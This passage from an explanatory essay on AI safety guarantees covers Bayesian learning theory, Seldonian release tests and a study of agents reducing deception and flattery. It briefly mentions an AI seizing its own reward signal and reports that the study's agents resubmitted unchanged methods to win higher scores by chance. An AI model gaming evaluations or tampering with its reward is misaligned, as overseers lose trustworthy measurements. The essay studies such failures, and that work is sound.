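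Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, admires the work but doubts some of its premises. Such guarantees usually assume the truth is among the hypotheses the AI considers. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in the real world, because a complete hypothesis would have to describe the computer running the AI. Kosoy and a colleague have developed hypotheses that leave parts of the world unspecified, but Byrnes worries that they may take too much computation. He also questions whether powerful AI will reason in the roughly Bayesian way the theory assumes. He expects specific dangers, such as an AI seizing control of its own reward signal, to need their own solutions.

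Kosoy replies that any reasonable learning algorithm, including deep learning, must eventually do about as well as a Bayesian one with some natural set of starting beliefs, although nobody can yet describe those beliefs. Until someone can, a user won't know which situations such a guarantee covers. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists Kosoy's work among the theory projects Safeguarded AI has supported, and marks it as closed.

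### Where a certificate is still useful

Seldonian methods could already help with failures of advanced AI that are measurable, frequent and reversible. A chatbot that agrees with users' false beliefs in 3 percent of conversations will do so in about 300 of every 10,000, and the company can usually withdraw it without lasting damage.

AI agents can now do much of the work of reducing such failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to reduce, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. The agents proposed training methods, tried them on small models and received scores on three to five benchmarks per failure. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not seen.

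In a summary of the study, Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20 percent. The comparison favors the agents because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) used another agent to reduce flattery, political bias and some kinds of jailbreak.

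Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers already knew how to measure, and people still had to choose and validate the benchmarks, which corresponds to writing g. How well they chose mattered, because the improvement didn't generalize when agents optimized for a single benchmark. So the study is good evidence that a failure becomes tractable once people can measure it well, but not that agents can decide what to measure.

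The study also shows what a safety test could add. A method failed the check on general ability only if the retrained model scored clearly worse than the original, so a small or noisy benchmark could miss a real decline. A Seldonian test instead rejects the new model unless the data show that any decline is within the limit. The agents also sometimes resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, which doesn't work if the test runs only once.

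A company could use such a test to decide whether to release an update. The company would first test the update on recorded requests, then release it to a small share of users and keep checking it with a sequential test. The second stage uses real requests, so there is no separate test for the updated model to detect. If the company makes 20 updates with δ at 0.05, on average at most one will pass when it should have failed, which is tolerable if the company can withdraw a bad update quickly.

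The company could also limit how much fine-tuning may worsen a known failure. If M is the measured failure rate, θ₀ the current model and θ the update, a limit of 2 percentage points gives

g(θ) = M(θ) − M(θ₀) − 0.02.

If both models answer the same 40,000 questions, Hoeffding's margin at δ = 0.05 is 1.22 points, so the update passes if its measured failure rate is at most 0.78 points above the current model's. If the result is NSF, the company keeps the current model, whose behavior in use it already knows.

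But if each month's update becomes the baseline for the next, twelve updates could raise the failure rate by 24 percentage points in a year without any of them breaking the limit. The company can prevent this by comparing every update with the original model.
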